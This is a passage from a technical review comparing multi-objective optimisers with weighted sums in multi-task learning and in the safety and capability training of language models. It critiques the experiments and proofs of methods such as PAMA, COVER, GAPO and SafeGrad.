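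The other mechanism is randomness. With three or more tasks, PCGrad projects the gradients in a random order, and GradDrop deletes gradient entries at random. This noise often leads training to solutions that are less sensitive to small changes in the parameters, which may generalise better. A version of GradDrop that deleted entries without regard to their signs did about as well as the original on the face dataset, so resolving disagreements between tasks seems to have contributed little.

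### Sweeping the weights

Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, tested whether optimisers reach tradeoffs that no fixed weights can match. They trained networks to translate English into French and either Chinese, German or Romanian. They set the weights by sampling, so that drawing 30% of the examples from French gave the French loss a weight of 0.3. For each pair of languages, they trained 54 models, combining nine sampling rates with six learning rates. They kept the networks small, at 120 million parameters, to make the languages compete for capacity, which should have favoured the optimisers.

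For French with Chinese and French with German, the optimisers, including MGDA, PCGrad, IMTL and GradNorm (which adjusts the weights to balance the gradients' lengths), gave results on the same frontier as the sweep. In most runs their weights hardly changed during training, so each acted like a weighted sum whose weights the developer had not chosen.

The researchers mainly compared losses, but they also scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations on a scale from 0 to 100. Across methods and weights, the scores ranged from roughly 28 to 33 for Chinese, 24 to 28 for German and 25 to 26 for Romanian. BLEU was a noisier measure than the loss because the researchers did not tune each model's procedure for generating translations.

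Romanian differed because it had only 0.6 million training examples, against 41 million for French. There was still a frontier on the training data, and the optimisers were on it, but the tradeoff disappeared on the test data. A split of about 30:70 between the languages was best for both, and only the sweep found it. The optimisers ended up near equal weights and did significantly worse. The regularisation hypothesis doesn't easily explain this, because success depended mainly on not overfitting the small Romanian dataset, which a regulariser should help with.

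On the street scenes, the optimisers were clearly worse than the sweep. The loss for segmentation (labelling pixels) was about ten times the depth loss, and most of the frontier came from models that gave segmentation a weight below 0.2. Kurin and colleagues had found equal weights good enough on the same two tasks, but they had compared them only with optimisers, and a method can match all of those and still be well short of the frontier.

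Xin and colleagues also showed that such comparisons can easily mislead. Researchers often try only three learning rates, each ten times the last. The choice of the first rate caused six to seven times as much variation in the final loss as the random seed did, so repeating a run with new seeds is a poor test of whether an optimiser is better. Published error rates for MGDA on the celebrity faces ranged from 8.25% to 10.82%, while in Xin and colleagues' own tests MGDA, PCGrad and the weighted sum were all between 9.2% and 9.6%.

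Computing separate gradients slowed training from about 11.5 steps per second to 4.8. With a similar slowdown, a weighted sum could train a network four times as deep, and the deeper network's frontier was better throughout. A developer fine-tuning a fixed base model can't make it deeper, and a deeper network also takes more compute to run after training. Still, to be worth using, the optimisers have to improve results more than other uses of the same computing time would.

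### More domains

In *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale*, Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi (2023) trained networks to recognise objects in six kinds of image, including photographs, sketches and clip art. In their smaller network, uniform weighting averaged 46.8% accuracy, compared with 42.5% to 42.8% for PCGrad, CAGrad and GradDrop, and it beat all three on every kind of image. An automated search for weights raised the average to 48.0%. The ordering was the same in a network four times as wide.

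According to the paper, nobody designed these optimisers for data in which each example belongs to only one domain. Safety training data often has this structure. On the celebrity-face dataset, where every picture has a label for every task, all the reported methods scored between 91.1% and 91.3% with a six-layer network.

The searched weights gave a better average than equal weights but did not dominate them. In the smaller network, accuracy on photographs rose from 55.6% to 60.4%, while accuracy on sketches fell from 46.6% to 45.0%. The search optimised the average, which can rise even when accuracy on one type of image falls. A developer who searched for weights using an average of safety and capability scores could lose safety in the same way.

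Royer and colleagues also measured how often gradients conflicted while networks trained on the faces. Conflicts became more frequent late in training even as the loss kept falling, and their frequency was almost uncorrelated with validation accuracy (0.06). *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?* (2024) found that training on several tasks strongly affects the optimisation path, but that this effect does not explain how well the model generalises. Both findings weaken the rationale for gradient surgery, which aims to remove conflict.

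### Harder and less similar tasks

The best evidence for the optimisers comes from *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization* (Gama and Grassi, 2025), which argues that earlier comparisons used tasks that were too easy or too similar. If two tasks have the same kind of loss, similar labels and similar learning speeds, their gradients stay about the same length. Most optimisers then choose nearly equal weights, much as MGDA, PCGrad, CAGrad and Nash-MTL all step in the same direction when two gradients have the same length. A comparison on such tasks therefore can't show whether the optimisers do better than uniform weighting.

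Gama and Grassi tested this with two overlapping digits. When the network had to classify both digits, or reconstruct both images, the optimisers performed about as well as uniform weighting. In the reconstruction case, every method was about 20% worse than separate networks for each digit, so the tasks interfered strongly, yet the optimisers didn't help. The optimisers seem to correct imbalance between tasks, which was absent in these experiments.

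The researchers then had the network classify one digit and reconstruct the other. They trained ten networks per method and compared them with single-task networks. Averaged over the two tasks, uniform weighting was 9.0% worse, PCGrad 8.2% and CAGrad 2.1%. CAGrad's gain over uniform weighting came from reconstruction, where it lost 2.6% instead of 16.9%. It lost slightly more on classification, 1.7% instead of 1.0%, so it doesn't dominate uniform weighting, but most people would accept that for the much better reconstruction.

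For the street scenes, they started from the two-task version that Kurin and colleagues used and made it harder in steps. They tuned the learning rate and regularisation for each method and trained the best setting three times. Shrinking the network made little difference. Uniform weighting fell behind IMTL once they added a third task, picking out individual objects, and the gap widened when they raised the number of pixel classes from 7 to 19. On the hardest version, uniform weighting was 5.3% worse than single-task networks and the best optimiser was 0.6% better.

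The largest gap was on QM9, a dataset of about 130,000 small molecules, where one network predicted 11 chemical properties. Uniform weighting was 136% worse than single-task networks on average, and Nash-MTL was 54% worse. Auto-Lambda, which learns its weights during training, did worse than uniform weighting, at 187% below the single-task networks. Most IMTL runs crashed, and RotoGrad failed to converge.

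Gama and Grassi connect these gaps to how well the gradients align. They averaged the cosine between each task's gradient and the mean gradient, which is 1 when all the gradients point the same way. The average was about 0.7 in the settings where uniform weighting kept up, 0.45 in the harder street-scene settings and 0.3 for the molecules. But this measure falls as tasks are added, even if none of them conflict. For m orthogonal gradients of equal length, it is 1/√m, which is 0.71 for two tasks, 0.58 for three and 0.30 for eleven. The number of tasks alone could explain much of the pattern.

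### Equal weights and well-chosen weights

Gama and Grassi also tested unequal fixed weights. They averaged the weights that an optimiser assigned over the course of training, then trained new networks on a weighted sum using these averages. *AutoScale* (Yang, Ikemura and colleagues, 2025) compared ten optimisers against equal weights and against the best of 20 sets of fixed weights. The table gives the average change from single-task networks, so higher is better.

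| Tasks | Study | Equal weights | Chosen fixed weights | Best optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify one digit, reconstruct the other | Gama and Grassi | −9.0% | −3.3% | −2.1% |
| Street scenes, three tasks, 19 classes | Gama and Grassi | −5.3% | +0.1% | +0.6% |
| Molecules, 11 tasks | Gama and Grassi | −135.7% | −53.7% | −53.6% |
| Self-driving data, two tasks | Yang and colleagues | −1.1% | +0.4% | −0.6% |
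| Street scenes, three tasks | Yang and colleagues | −10.6% | +1.4% | +0.9% |
| Indoor scenes, three tasks | Yang and colleagues | −1.0% | +6.7% | +6.4% |

Equal weights came last in every row, so they don't suffice on these tasks. Well-chosen weights were never more than about a percentage point behind the best optimiser, so the claim that they suffice is much better supported. Small gaps between the last two columns mean little, because the researchers picked the best of several optimisers and, in Yang and colleagues' case, the best of 20 sets of weights. A developer who has to commit to one optimiser in advance could do far worse. On Yang and colleagues' street scenes, PCGrad scored −10.1% and MGDA −22.9%.

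The molecule results support fixed weights less than they appear to. The weights came from runs of Nash-MTL, so the results don't show that anyone could have found them without such an optimiser. The weights were also fragile. Those from Nash-MTL's best run gave results from about −50% to −95%, and the figure in the table comes from weights recorded at a lower learning rate.

The results for equal weights also depend on the units of the losses, so a good result may only reflect a convenient choice of units. *SIMS* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes removing this dependence by taking the logarithm of each loss, which turns a change of units into an added constant.

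### The cost of finding good weights

Supporters of the optimisers can fairly reply that good weights take a lot of compute to find. The search by Yang and colleagues took 20 training runs, and a single run on the self-driving data took 156 hours. An optimiser needs only one run once its settings are fixed, although each step takes longer. On that dataset a PCGrad step took 2.6 times as long as a weighted-sum step, so the search took about as long as eight PCGrad runs.

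The number of runs needed to search for good weights rises steeply with the number of objectives. Suppose a developer fixes one weight at 1 and tries nine values for each of the others. Two objectives then require 9 runs, three require 81, and the 11 chemical properties would require about 3.5 billion. With that many objectives, an optimiser that gives a reasonable result in one run has a clear advantage. FAMO, which adjusts the weights using only the values of the losses, needs little more computation per step than a weighted sum. On the molecules it was 57% worse than single-task networks, close to Nash-MTL. It is not reliably good, however, and on the self-driving data it scored −2.9%, worse than equal weights.

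Researchers have also found ways to search that take less computation. Royer and colleagues trained 12 networks in parallel on the six kinds of image. Every five epochs they replaced the worst quarter with copies of the best, with slightly altered task weights, and at the end they trained a new network with the task weights they had found. They also found that the ranking of different task weights changed little with network size, so a developer could search with a small model first. AutoScale, Yang and colleagues' own method, needs only one run. It searches for weights that balance the tasks' gradients during the first fifth of training, then keeps those weights fixed. Its best version came within about 1.4 percentage points of the searched weights on all three datasets.

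### Safety and capability as two unlike tasks

With one safety loss and one capability loss, the developer has only one relative weight to choose, so nine runs give a reasonable sweep. Those runs also produce nine operating points to compare, whereas a gradient-surgery method produces one per run. If capability has several parts, such as coding and mathematics, the developer can fix their proportions and vary only the weight on safety. This keeps the search small but leaves some tradeoffs unexplored.

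Safety and capability also differ from each other. The safety dataset may be much smaller, its loss may be on a different scale, and the model may learn to refuse long before it learns to write better code. Equal weights were a poor choice in the two experiments that most resemble this situation. When a network classified one digit and reconstructed another, the newer optimisers did much better than equal weights. When a small Romanian dataset competed with a large French one, a well-chosen sampling rate did much better than the optimisers.

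Gradient surgery may have less to correct in large language models than in these networks. *PiKE* (2025) reports that gradient conflicts are common in vision and in small language models but rare in large-scale language-model training, where tasks' gradients usually agree or are nearly at right angles. Without a conflict, PCGrad takes the same step as uniform weighting. However, *PiKE* is about mixing training data from different tasks. Gradients could conflict much more often between examples that teach a model to refuse and examples that teach it to answer similar-looking questions.

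## Do they beat a weighted sum when aligning language models?

Four recent studies compare multi-objective optimisers with a weighted sum on language models. Each introduces a new method that did better than the weighted sum in at least some tests. But in most of these tests the weighted sum had one fixed set of weights. In multi-task learning, this kind of comparison made the optimisers look better than they were. Only one study varied the weights on helpfulness and harmlessness, and its method did better only when the weights were fairly balanced.

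### PAMA and its proof

*Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) introduces PAMA, a method for RLHF with several rewards, and offers a proof that it converges to a Pareto stationary point. The abstract describes this as a point "where no objective can be improved without degrading at least one other", which is the definition of a Pareto optimal point. The paper later defines stationarity correctly and calls it a necessary condition for optimality, but a developer who read only the abstract would expect too much.

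PAMA builds on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the most common reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF. PPO estimates an advantage for each response, which is how much better it scores than the model was expected to on that prompt. It then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. When there are several rewards, each response has a separate advantage for each reward.

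PAMA sets every negative advantage to zero, so the model learns only from responses that score better than expected. He and Maghsudi chose this to make training more stable, and their proof also depends on it.

The next change avoids MGDA's search for the shortest vector, which needs a separate gradient for each objective, with billions of entries. On any one response, each objective's gradient is the same vector multiplied by that objective's advantage Aᵢ. For weights cᵢ, this gives an upper bound:

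‖Σ cᵢ∇Lᵢ‖² ≤ (Σ cᵢAᵢ)² × ‖∇π/π₀‖²

The weights don't affect the second factor, so PAMA picks the weights that minimise the first. A weighted average of the advantages can be any number between the smallest and the largest, and PAMA takes the one closest to zero. Since no advantage is negative after clipping, that number is always the smallest advantage.

Suppose a response has an advantage of 3 on harmlessness and 1 on length. PAMA treats it as having an advantage of 1. If its advantage on length is −0.5 instead, PAMA clips this to 0 and puts all the weight on length, so the model learns nothing from the response. Uniform weighting would have given the response an average advantage of 1.25 and made the model more likely to produce it.

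The proof, in an appendix, writes g for the smallest advantage and G for the combined gradient. It shows that a step lowers loss i by at least

(η/g)(Aᵢ − g)‖G‖²

Because the losses can fall only so far in total, He and Maghsudi conclude that ‖G‖ must shrink to zero. This doesn't follow, because Aᵢ equals g for the objective with the smallest advantage, which makes the bound zero however large G is. The gap is easy to close, since an earlier line of the same proof shows that every loss falls by at least a fixed multiple of ‖G‖² at half the largest learning rate they allow. A more serious problem is that the proof treats the model's output as a single probability. Real training changes the probabilities of many responses at once, and a step that is good for one response can undo progress on another.

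Even if the proof were repaired, it would guarantee little. When PAMA clips an objective's advantage, that objective's gradient on the response becomes zero, and so does the combined gradient. This meets the definition of Pareto stationarity because all the weight is on the clipped objective. Ordinary PPO would still make the response less likely in order to improve that objective. If every response in a batch is below expectations on at least one reward, PAMA's combined gradient is zero no matter how good or bad the model is.

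### What PAMA achieved

He and Maghsudi compared PAMA with a weighted sum and with an approximation of MGDA. They trained GPT-2 (125 million parameters) to write long, positive film reviews and Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) to give long, harmless answers. The table shows average rewards on test prompts.

| Method | GPT-2: sentiment | GPT-2: length | Llama 2: harmlessness | Llama 2: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
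| Weighted sum | 1.62 | 1.23 | −0.13 | 5.35 |
| MGDA approximation | 1.47 | 1.19 | −0.28 | 9.08 |
| PAMA | 2.32 | 1.42 | 0.44 | 3.14 |

In a third experiment, on humour and length with a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, PAMA dominated both alternatives. It improved both humour and length, while the weighted sum increased length but barely improved humour.

Only the Llama 2 result concerns safety. PAMA's answers were the most harmless in that experiment, but also the shortest. The length reward is the number of characters divided by 140, so the scores correspond to averages of about 440 characters for PAMA, 750 for the weighted sum and 1,270 for MGDA. None of the three methods dominates another, yet He and Maghsudi write that PAMA "effectively optimizes both harmlessness and length". They ran each method once on this model and tried only one set of fixed weights for the weighted sum, which they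 don't state. A weighted sum with more weight on harmlessness might have produced much the same model as PAMA did.

The MGDA results are also weak evidence about MGDA itself. The version tested computed its weights from the unclipped advantages, using the same bound as PAMA, without comparing the objectives' actual gradients.

### Nine algorithms and three small models

Lu and Jiang ran a much broader comparison, in which PAMA did badly. They tested nine existing algorithms: uniform weighting, the Lagrangian method, smooth Tchebycheff scalarization, dynamic reward weighting, PAMA, MGDA, GradNorm, Nash-MTL and FAMO. The study covers six datasets and nine models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, though not every combination of dataset and model.

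The main comparison used three small models and MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Each response received three rewards, each 0 or 1. Accuracy required the right final answer, clarity required a marked answer and visible steps, and conciseness required a response shorter than the average so far in training.

Lu and Jiang looked for what they call cross-objective interference, in which an objective's score falls from its peak by more than 15% of its range, and by more than a measure of noise, while at least one other objective improves. It occurred in 19 of 30 runs, including those with their own method, and accuracy was the objective that fell every time. Eighteen of these 19 runs were on the two Qwen2.5 models. On the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy fell from its peak by 14 percentage points with uniform weighting and by 42 with MGDA.

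PAMA failed to learn the task on two of the three models and hardly changed the third. The failure on the Qwen2.5 base model doesn't count as interference, because accuracy never rose and so couldn't fall from a peak. PAMA's design may explain this failure. Before training, the model solved 2% of the test problems and wrote clearly 3% of the time, so very few responses would have beaten expectations on all three rewards at once.

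On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a weighted sum with uniform weights was the only method to interfere. Its accuracy fell 20 points from its peak as responses shrank to about 210 tokens, while every other method except PAMA improved all three objectives. This is the study's best evidence for the alternatives, but each method was run only once. When Lu and Jiang repeated the experiment with GRPO, a widely used relative of PPO, uniform weighting did not interfere on this model. It ended at 62% accuracy, level with their own method.

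Interference also doesn't show that a method has missed the frontier. The Qwen2.5 base model ended at 53.5% accuracy with responses of about 505 tokens when trained on accuracy alone, and at 35.9% with about 113 tokens under uniform weighting. Shorter answers to mathematics problems are probably less accurate, and with equal weights a point of conciseness adds as much to the objective as a point of accuracy. The fall in accuracy may therefore be partly due to the choice of weights.

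The accuracy figures are noisy too. Lu and Jiang tested on a fifth of each dataset, which is only 100 problems here, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 5 points. The highest of many noisy scores also tends to overstate the true peak. Some of the measured drop is therefore noise, although training on accuracy alone produced a drop of only 6 points under the same conditions.

Gradient surgery would have had little to correct in these runs, because the dot products between the objectives' gradients were mostly positive or close to zero, even for models whose accuracy fell.

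### A weighted sum with several weights

Lu and Jiang varied the fixed weights on IFEval, a test of whether a model follows checkable instructions such as a word limit. The rewards were the share of instructions followed, conciseness, and a "helpfulness" score that increases with word count up to 150 words. The table shows some of the results, each averaged over three runs. The weights are in the order of the columns.

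| Method | Helpfulness | Instructions followed | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform weighting | 0.715 | 0.693 | 0.904 |
| Weighted sum (0.45, 0.30, 0.25) | 0.954 | 0.626 | 0.923 |
| Weighted sum (0.55, 0.25, 0.20) | 0.993 | 0.612 | 0.957 |
| MGDA | 1.000 | 0.541 | 0.959 |
| FAMO | 0.998 | 0.485 | 0.987 |
| Nash-MTL | 0.628 | 0.674 | 0.961 |
| GradNorm | 0.921 | 0.675 | 0.772 |
| PAMA | 0.969 | 0.258 | 0.068 |

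The weighted sum with 0.55 on helpfulness came within one point of MGDA on helpfulness and conciseness, and its instruction-following rate was 7 points higher. Lu and Jiang tried four weighted sums, and none of the nine other methods, including their own, dominated any of them. This agrees with the multi-task results, but they used one small model and measured helpfulness by word count.

### The covariance law

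To explain interference, Lu and Jiang analyse one small training step. The ideal version of that step has the same form as RLHF's ideal solution, with each response's old probability multiplied by exp(ηs), where s is the response's weighted total reward. They prove that the expected value of any single reward r then changes by

η × Cov(r, s)

to first order, averaged over prompts. The covariance is positive if responses with a high total also tend to score well on r. If it is negative, training on the total makes r worse.

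Suppose a model gives a long, unclear but correct answer half the time and a short, clear but wrong one otherwise. With equal weights on accuracy, clarity and conciseness, the correct answer totals 1/3 and the wrong one 2/3. The covariance between accuracy and the total is −1/12, so a step with η = 0.1 lowers accuracy by about 0.8 percentage points. If accuracy instead has a weight of 0.6 and the others 0.2 each, the totals become 0.6 and 0.4, and the step raises accuracy.

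The second half of this example is true in general. For a weighted sum, Cov(r, s) includes the variance of r multiplied by r's weight. As long as r varies between responses, a large enough weight makes the covariance positive. According to the law, a developer can therefore always stop an objective from falling at the next step by giving it more weight, though other objectives may get worse as a result.

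The law fits only some of the data. On IFEval, helpfulness had a negative covariance on 42% of the training prompts under uniform weighting, and it fell 4 points by the end of training. On MATH-500, negative covariances were very rare, yet accuracy fell from about 50% to 36%. Lu and Jiang attribute this mismatch to the fact that the law describes only a single step. Overfitting could also have contributed, because they measured covariance on the 300 training problems and accuracy on the test problems.

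They suggest a second mechanism to explain why some models are affected so much more than others. In their analysis, training is more likely to stall when a model gives the best response a low probability. The analysis depends on quantities that take too much computation to calculate for a real language model, so it can't yet be used to predict which models will interfere.

Their method, COVER, uses the law to control the weights. It tracks a running average of the covariance between each reward and the responses' influence on the update. When a reward's average is below a chosen target, COVER raises the weight on that reward. Otherwise it behaves like a weighted sum, and it never needs separate gradients.

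With the highest target Lu and Jiang tried, accuracy on the Qwen2.5 base model ended at 43.5% instead of 35.8%, while conciseness fell from 95.9% to 85.9%. The covariance never reached the target, so COVER raised the weight on accuracy at every step, from 33% to 74% of the total. They did not compare this result with a weighted sum that gives accuracy most of the weight from the start, because they tested unequal fixed weights only on IFEval. They acknowledge that COVER protects one objective at another's expense and is not a Pareto improvement. On a 7-billion-parameter model, only the lowest target reliably reduced the fall in accuracy.

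### A safety test with no room to improve

One of the six datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF, concerns safety, but we can learn almost nothing about the safety-capability tradeoff from this test because the model's harmlessness score had almost no room to improve. The score, which came from a toxicity classifier, was 0.999 before training and 0.999 afterwards with both uniform weighting and COVER, the only two methods tested on this dataset. COVER still raised the weight on harmlessness at every step, from 0.33 to 2.25.

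As Lu and Jiang point out, the classifier detects toxic language, not compliance with harmful requests. Polite instructions for making a bomb could score as perfectly harmless. The other rewards were conciseness and another word count. Their general findings about interference may still apply to safety training, but they are based on measures such as accuracy, clarity and length.

### GAPO on helpfulness and harmlessness

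*Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested the tradeoff more directly. Its method, GAPO, is MGDA with each gradient divided by its length raised to a power p, either 1 or 2, to counter MGDA's bias towards the objective with the shorter gradient.

They trained Mistral-7B with PPO, using one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. The table shows how the same two reward models scored responses to the PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts.

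| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69.2% |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 38.9% |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68.4% |
| Fast RL | 6.93 | 6.08 | 79.8% |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 79.6% |
| GAPO, p = 1 | 7.48 | 7.92 | 83.8% |
| GAPO, p = 2 | 7.67 | 6.81 | 82.2% |

These objectives conflict strongly. The model trained only on harmlessness refused most prompts, which made it both the safest and the least helpful. Both versions of GAPO dominated MGDA, Fast RL (which adapts the reward weights during training) and Safe RLHF, a Lagrangian method. Safe RLHF may have done poorly because the starting model already nearly met the method's safety target, so the method soon reduced the weight on harmlessness. A stricter target might have improved its results.

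The table doesn't include a fixed weighted sum. Li and colleagues compared one separately with P-GAPO, a variant that lets the developer set weights. They trained models with each method, setting the weight on helpfulness to 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. P-GAPO did better at 0.4 and 0.6, and the weighted sum did slightly better at 0.2 and 0.8. This is the most relevant evidence for a developer in the four studies, and it moderately favours the new method.

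However, P-GAPO is much closer to a weighted sum than to MGDA. It divides each gradient by its length and adds the results with fixed weights, but doesn't compute a direction that improves both objectives. This is equivalent to using a weighted sum of the original losses, with weights that change with the gradients' lengths. If the ratio of those lengths stays fairly constant during training, some fixed weighted sum would follow nearly the same path. A weight of 0.4 also means different things in the two methods, so comparing their whole fronts is more useful, but four points per method give only a rough picture of each front.

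With p = 1 and two objectives, GAPO just adds the unit gradients, because MGDA gives them equal weights. In an appendix, Li and colleagues write the update with the weights applied to the original losses, which in this case would be exactly uniform weighting. This is probably a slip in notation, because the main text applies the weights to the normalised gradients.

Li and colleagues describe GAPO in their abstract as converging towards a Pareto optimal solution. Their theorems show only that GAPO's direction improves every objective at first order when the current point isn't Pareto stationary. Even that guarantee doesn't quite cover the experiments, because they computed GAPO's weights from the gradients of the model's last layer to save memory. A direction that improves both objectives in the last layer may not do so in the rest of the network.

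The reward models used in training also produced the main scores, so part of the gain could come from exploiting those models' errors. To check, Li and colleagues also had GPT-4o compare responses to 129 ordinary prompts and 83 designed to provoke harmful answers. GAPO with p = 1 again did well on both objectives, and clearly better than with p = 2. GPT-4o did not judge P-GAPO against the weighted sum, so this check doesn't cover the comparison with swept weights.

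### MGDA-Decoupled

*MGDA-DECOUPLED* (Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska, 2026) used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. DPO's loss is the reward model's loss from RLHF, with the reward replaced by β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)). Each objective has its own pairs, so it has its own loss.

Their method divides each gradient by its loss, finds MGDA's weights for the results, and applies those weights to the original gradients. Objectives with a large loss and a small gradient get more weight, because they are probably further from their optimum. The paper describes the result as a shared descent direction, but applying the weights to the original gradients can make one of the losses rise. Suppose the losses are 4 and 1, with gradients (4, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8). After division both gradients have length 1, so the weights are equal and the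 combined gradient is (1.7, 0.4). Its dot product with the second gradient is −0.7, so a small descent step increases the second loss. The problem disappears when the losses are equal, as DPO losses are at the start of training.

Although Vári-Kakas and colleagues use helpfulness against harmlessness as a motivating example, they did not test harmlessness. Their four objectives were helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. GPT-4o compared each model's responses with the best-rated responses in the dataset:

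| Method | Gemma 2 (2.6B): wins | Gemma 2: losses | Qwen2.5 (0.5B): wins | Qwen2.5: losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.3% | 41.5% | 16.6% | 80.7% |
| Uniform weighting | 55.7% | 40.9% | 18.5% | 78.6% |
| MGDA with unit gradients | 55.6% | 41.2% | 18.5% | 78.6% |
| MGDA-Decoupled | 56.3% | 40.3% | 18.8% | 78.2% |

On Gemma 2, MGDA-Decoupled won 56.5% of the helpfulness comparisons and uniform weighting won 56.3%. Measured by wins minus losses, MGDA-Decoupled was ahead on all four objectives with both models, but by at most 1.4 points. The researchers tested statistical significance only against the starting model, so it isn't clear that MGDA-Decoupled really beats uniform weighting. MGDA with unit gradients, which uses the same idea as GAPO, was no better than uniform weighting overall.

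Based on the multi-task experiments, we would expect small differences here. The four objectives share the same prompts, responses and form of loss, so they resemble the pairs of similar tasks on which Gama and Grassi found no benefit from the optimisers. Vári-Kakas and colleagues expect larger gains on objectives that conflict more, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. They chose equal weights as a neutral baseline and did not try other weights.

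Experiments by Vári-Kakas and colleagues also weaken the case for using PAMA to avoid MGDA's calculations. He and Maghsudi estimate that choosing the weights for ten objectives and ten billion parameters takes about 10¹² operations with MGDA and 10 with PAMA. But every method also has to run the model forwards and backwards, and Vári-Kakas and colleagues found that with four objectives, choosing MGDA's weights added negligible overhead to that work. Memory for several full gradients can still be a problem, as it was for GAPO.

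### What a fair test would need

In multi-task learning, the optimisers often beat equal weights but rarely beat well-chosen weights by much. The advantage over equal weights holds only partly for language models. GAPO's normalised gradients worked well, and MGDA-Decoupled was slightly ahead of equal weights, but plain MGDA lost far more accuracy than uniform weighting on one Qwen2.5 model. The IFEval results support the finding about well-chosen weights, while the comparison with P-GAPO does not rule out a real advantage at balanced weights. Neither result settles the question for safety and capability.

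A fair test would need a safety score that measures compliance with harmful requests and still has room to improve. It would also need a capability score, such as performance on coding or mathematics problems, since a helpfulness reward can rise while those abilities decline. The reward models used for training should not also be used for evaluation. The test should try as many weightings of the weighted sum as the computing budget allows, and spend the same total budget on tuning the optimiser's settings, including how it normalises gradients. Both methods need several runs per setting, because a lead of one or two points could easily come from the random seed.

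GAPO's experiment would be a good place to start. With two objectives, GAPO with p = 1 is P-GAPO with equal weights, so it falls between the two settings where P-GAPO did better than the weighted sum. Training weighted sums with several weights between 0.4 and 0.6 would show whether any of them match GAPO's scores of 7.48 for helpfulness and 7.92 for harmlessness.

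## What do projection methods for safety training guarantee?

Projection methods protect one objective, at least for a small step, by removing the part of the other objective's update that would affect it. PCGrad projects both of two conflicting gradients, so it adjusts each objective's update to protect the other. SafeGrad, OGPSA and NSPO project only one gradient. SafeGrad does this to protect safety while a model learns a customer's task, while OGPSA and NSPO do it to protect general abilities during safety training.

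### SafeGrad

When a company fine-tunes a model on a customer's data, harmful examples in the data can weaken the model's safety training. In *SafeGrad*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the cosine between the customer's gradient and the safety gradient. It was 0.02 with clean data and −0.16 when all the data were harmful.

SafeGrad computes the customer's gradient u and the safety gradient s at every step. If their dot product is negative, it replaces u with

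u′ = u − (u·s / ‖s‖²) s

and steps against u′ + ρs, where ρ is a weight that the developer sets. If the gradients don't conflict, u stays as it is.

The paper contains no theorem, but the formula implies that a small step lowers the safety loss by ηρ‖s‖² whenever the gradients conflict, because u′ is perpendicular to s. The same step can raise the loss on the customer's task. For example, with s = (4, 0), u = (−1, 1) and ρ = 1, the direction is (4, 1), which lowers the safety loss by 16η and raises the customer's loss by 3η. A plain sum of the two gradients would lower the safety loss by 12η and raise the customer's loss by 2η.

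If we rearrange the formula, SafeGrad turns out to be a weighted sum with a changing weight:

u′ + ρs = u + (ρ + |u·s| / ‖s‖²) s

When the gradients conflict, projection raises the weight on safety, in this example from 1 to 1.25. A large enough fixed weight would also lower the safety loss at every such step, so the natural baseline is a weighted sum, tested with several values of ρ. Yi and colleagues did not test this. Their closest baseline was SafeInstr, which mixes 100 safety examples into the customer's 1,000. This gives safety about a tenth of the weight of the customer's task, whereas SafeGrad used ρ = 1.

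SafeGrad uses the same 100 examples to define the direction it protects. Its safety loss is the KL divergence between the original model and the current one on these prompts. The customer's task was to classify the sentiment of film reviews. The table shows the share of responses to harmful requests that a safety classifier flagged, averaged over runs in which 5% to 25% of the customer's data were harmful.

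| Method | Gemma 3 (4B) | Llama 3 (8B) | Qwen2.5 (7B) | Task accuracy, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 49.4% | 53.1% | 45.5% | 94.8% |
| SafeInstr | 22.8% | 31.6% | 30.3% | 94.7% |
| PTST | 11.7% | 16.3% | 9.8% | 94.1% |
| SafeGrad | 4.0% | 2.9% | 5.8% | 94.4% |

PTST fine-tunes without a safety instruction in the prompt and adds one when people use the model.

These are large improvements, but the projection may not explain most of them. On Gemma, when a fifth of the data was harmful, SafeInstr left 32.7% of responses unsafe. SafeGrad with an ordinary loss on example refusals left 11.7%, and switching to the KL loss reduced this to 4.4%. The first drop reflects both projection and a much larger safety weight, and the second comes from the change of loss. A weighted sum with the KL loss and ρ = 1 would have separated these effects. The experiments also measured capability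 only on the customer's task, so they don't show whether the model kept its other abilities.

### OGPSA

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, treat part of the alignment tax as forgetting. Their method, orthogonal gradient projection for safety alignment (OGPSA), first computes the gradient of the loss on each of several small reference datasets. It then converts these gradients into perpendicular unit vectors e₁, …, eₖ that span the same directions, and subtracts the safety gradient's component along each:

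s̃ = s − (s·e₁)e₁ − … − (s·eₖ)eₖ

Suppose the safety gradient is s = (4, 0) and the only reference gradient is c = (−1, 1). Removing the component of s along c gives s̃ = (2, 2). To first order, a small step of −ηs̃ lowers the safety loss by 8η and leaves the reference loss unchanged.

Sun and colleagues prove that −s̃ lowers the safety loss fastest, for a given step length, among all directions that leave every reference loss unchanged at first order. Any such direction v is perpendicular to the reference gradients, so s·v equals s̃·v, which is most negative when v points opposite to s̃. They state that this is a local result about the chosen losses and doesn't guarantee that benchmark scores won't drop.

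Unlike SafeGrad, OGPSA also projects when the gradients agree, so it removes helpful components of the update as well as harmful ones. If s = (2, 0) and c = (1, 0), the projected gradient s̃ is zero and training stops. The point isn't Pareto stationary, because a small step against either gradient would lower both losses. The gradients are unlikely to align exactly in a large model, but the example shows that a method can guarantee that it protects an objective without guaranteeing that training stops at a Pareto-stationary point.

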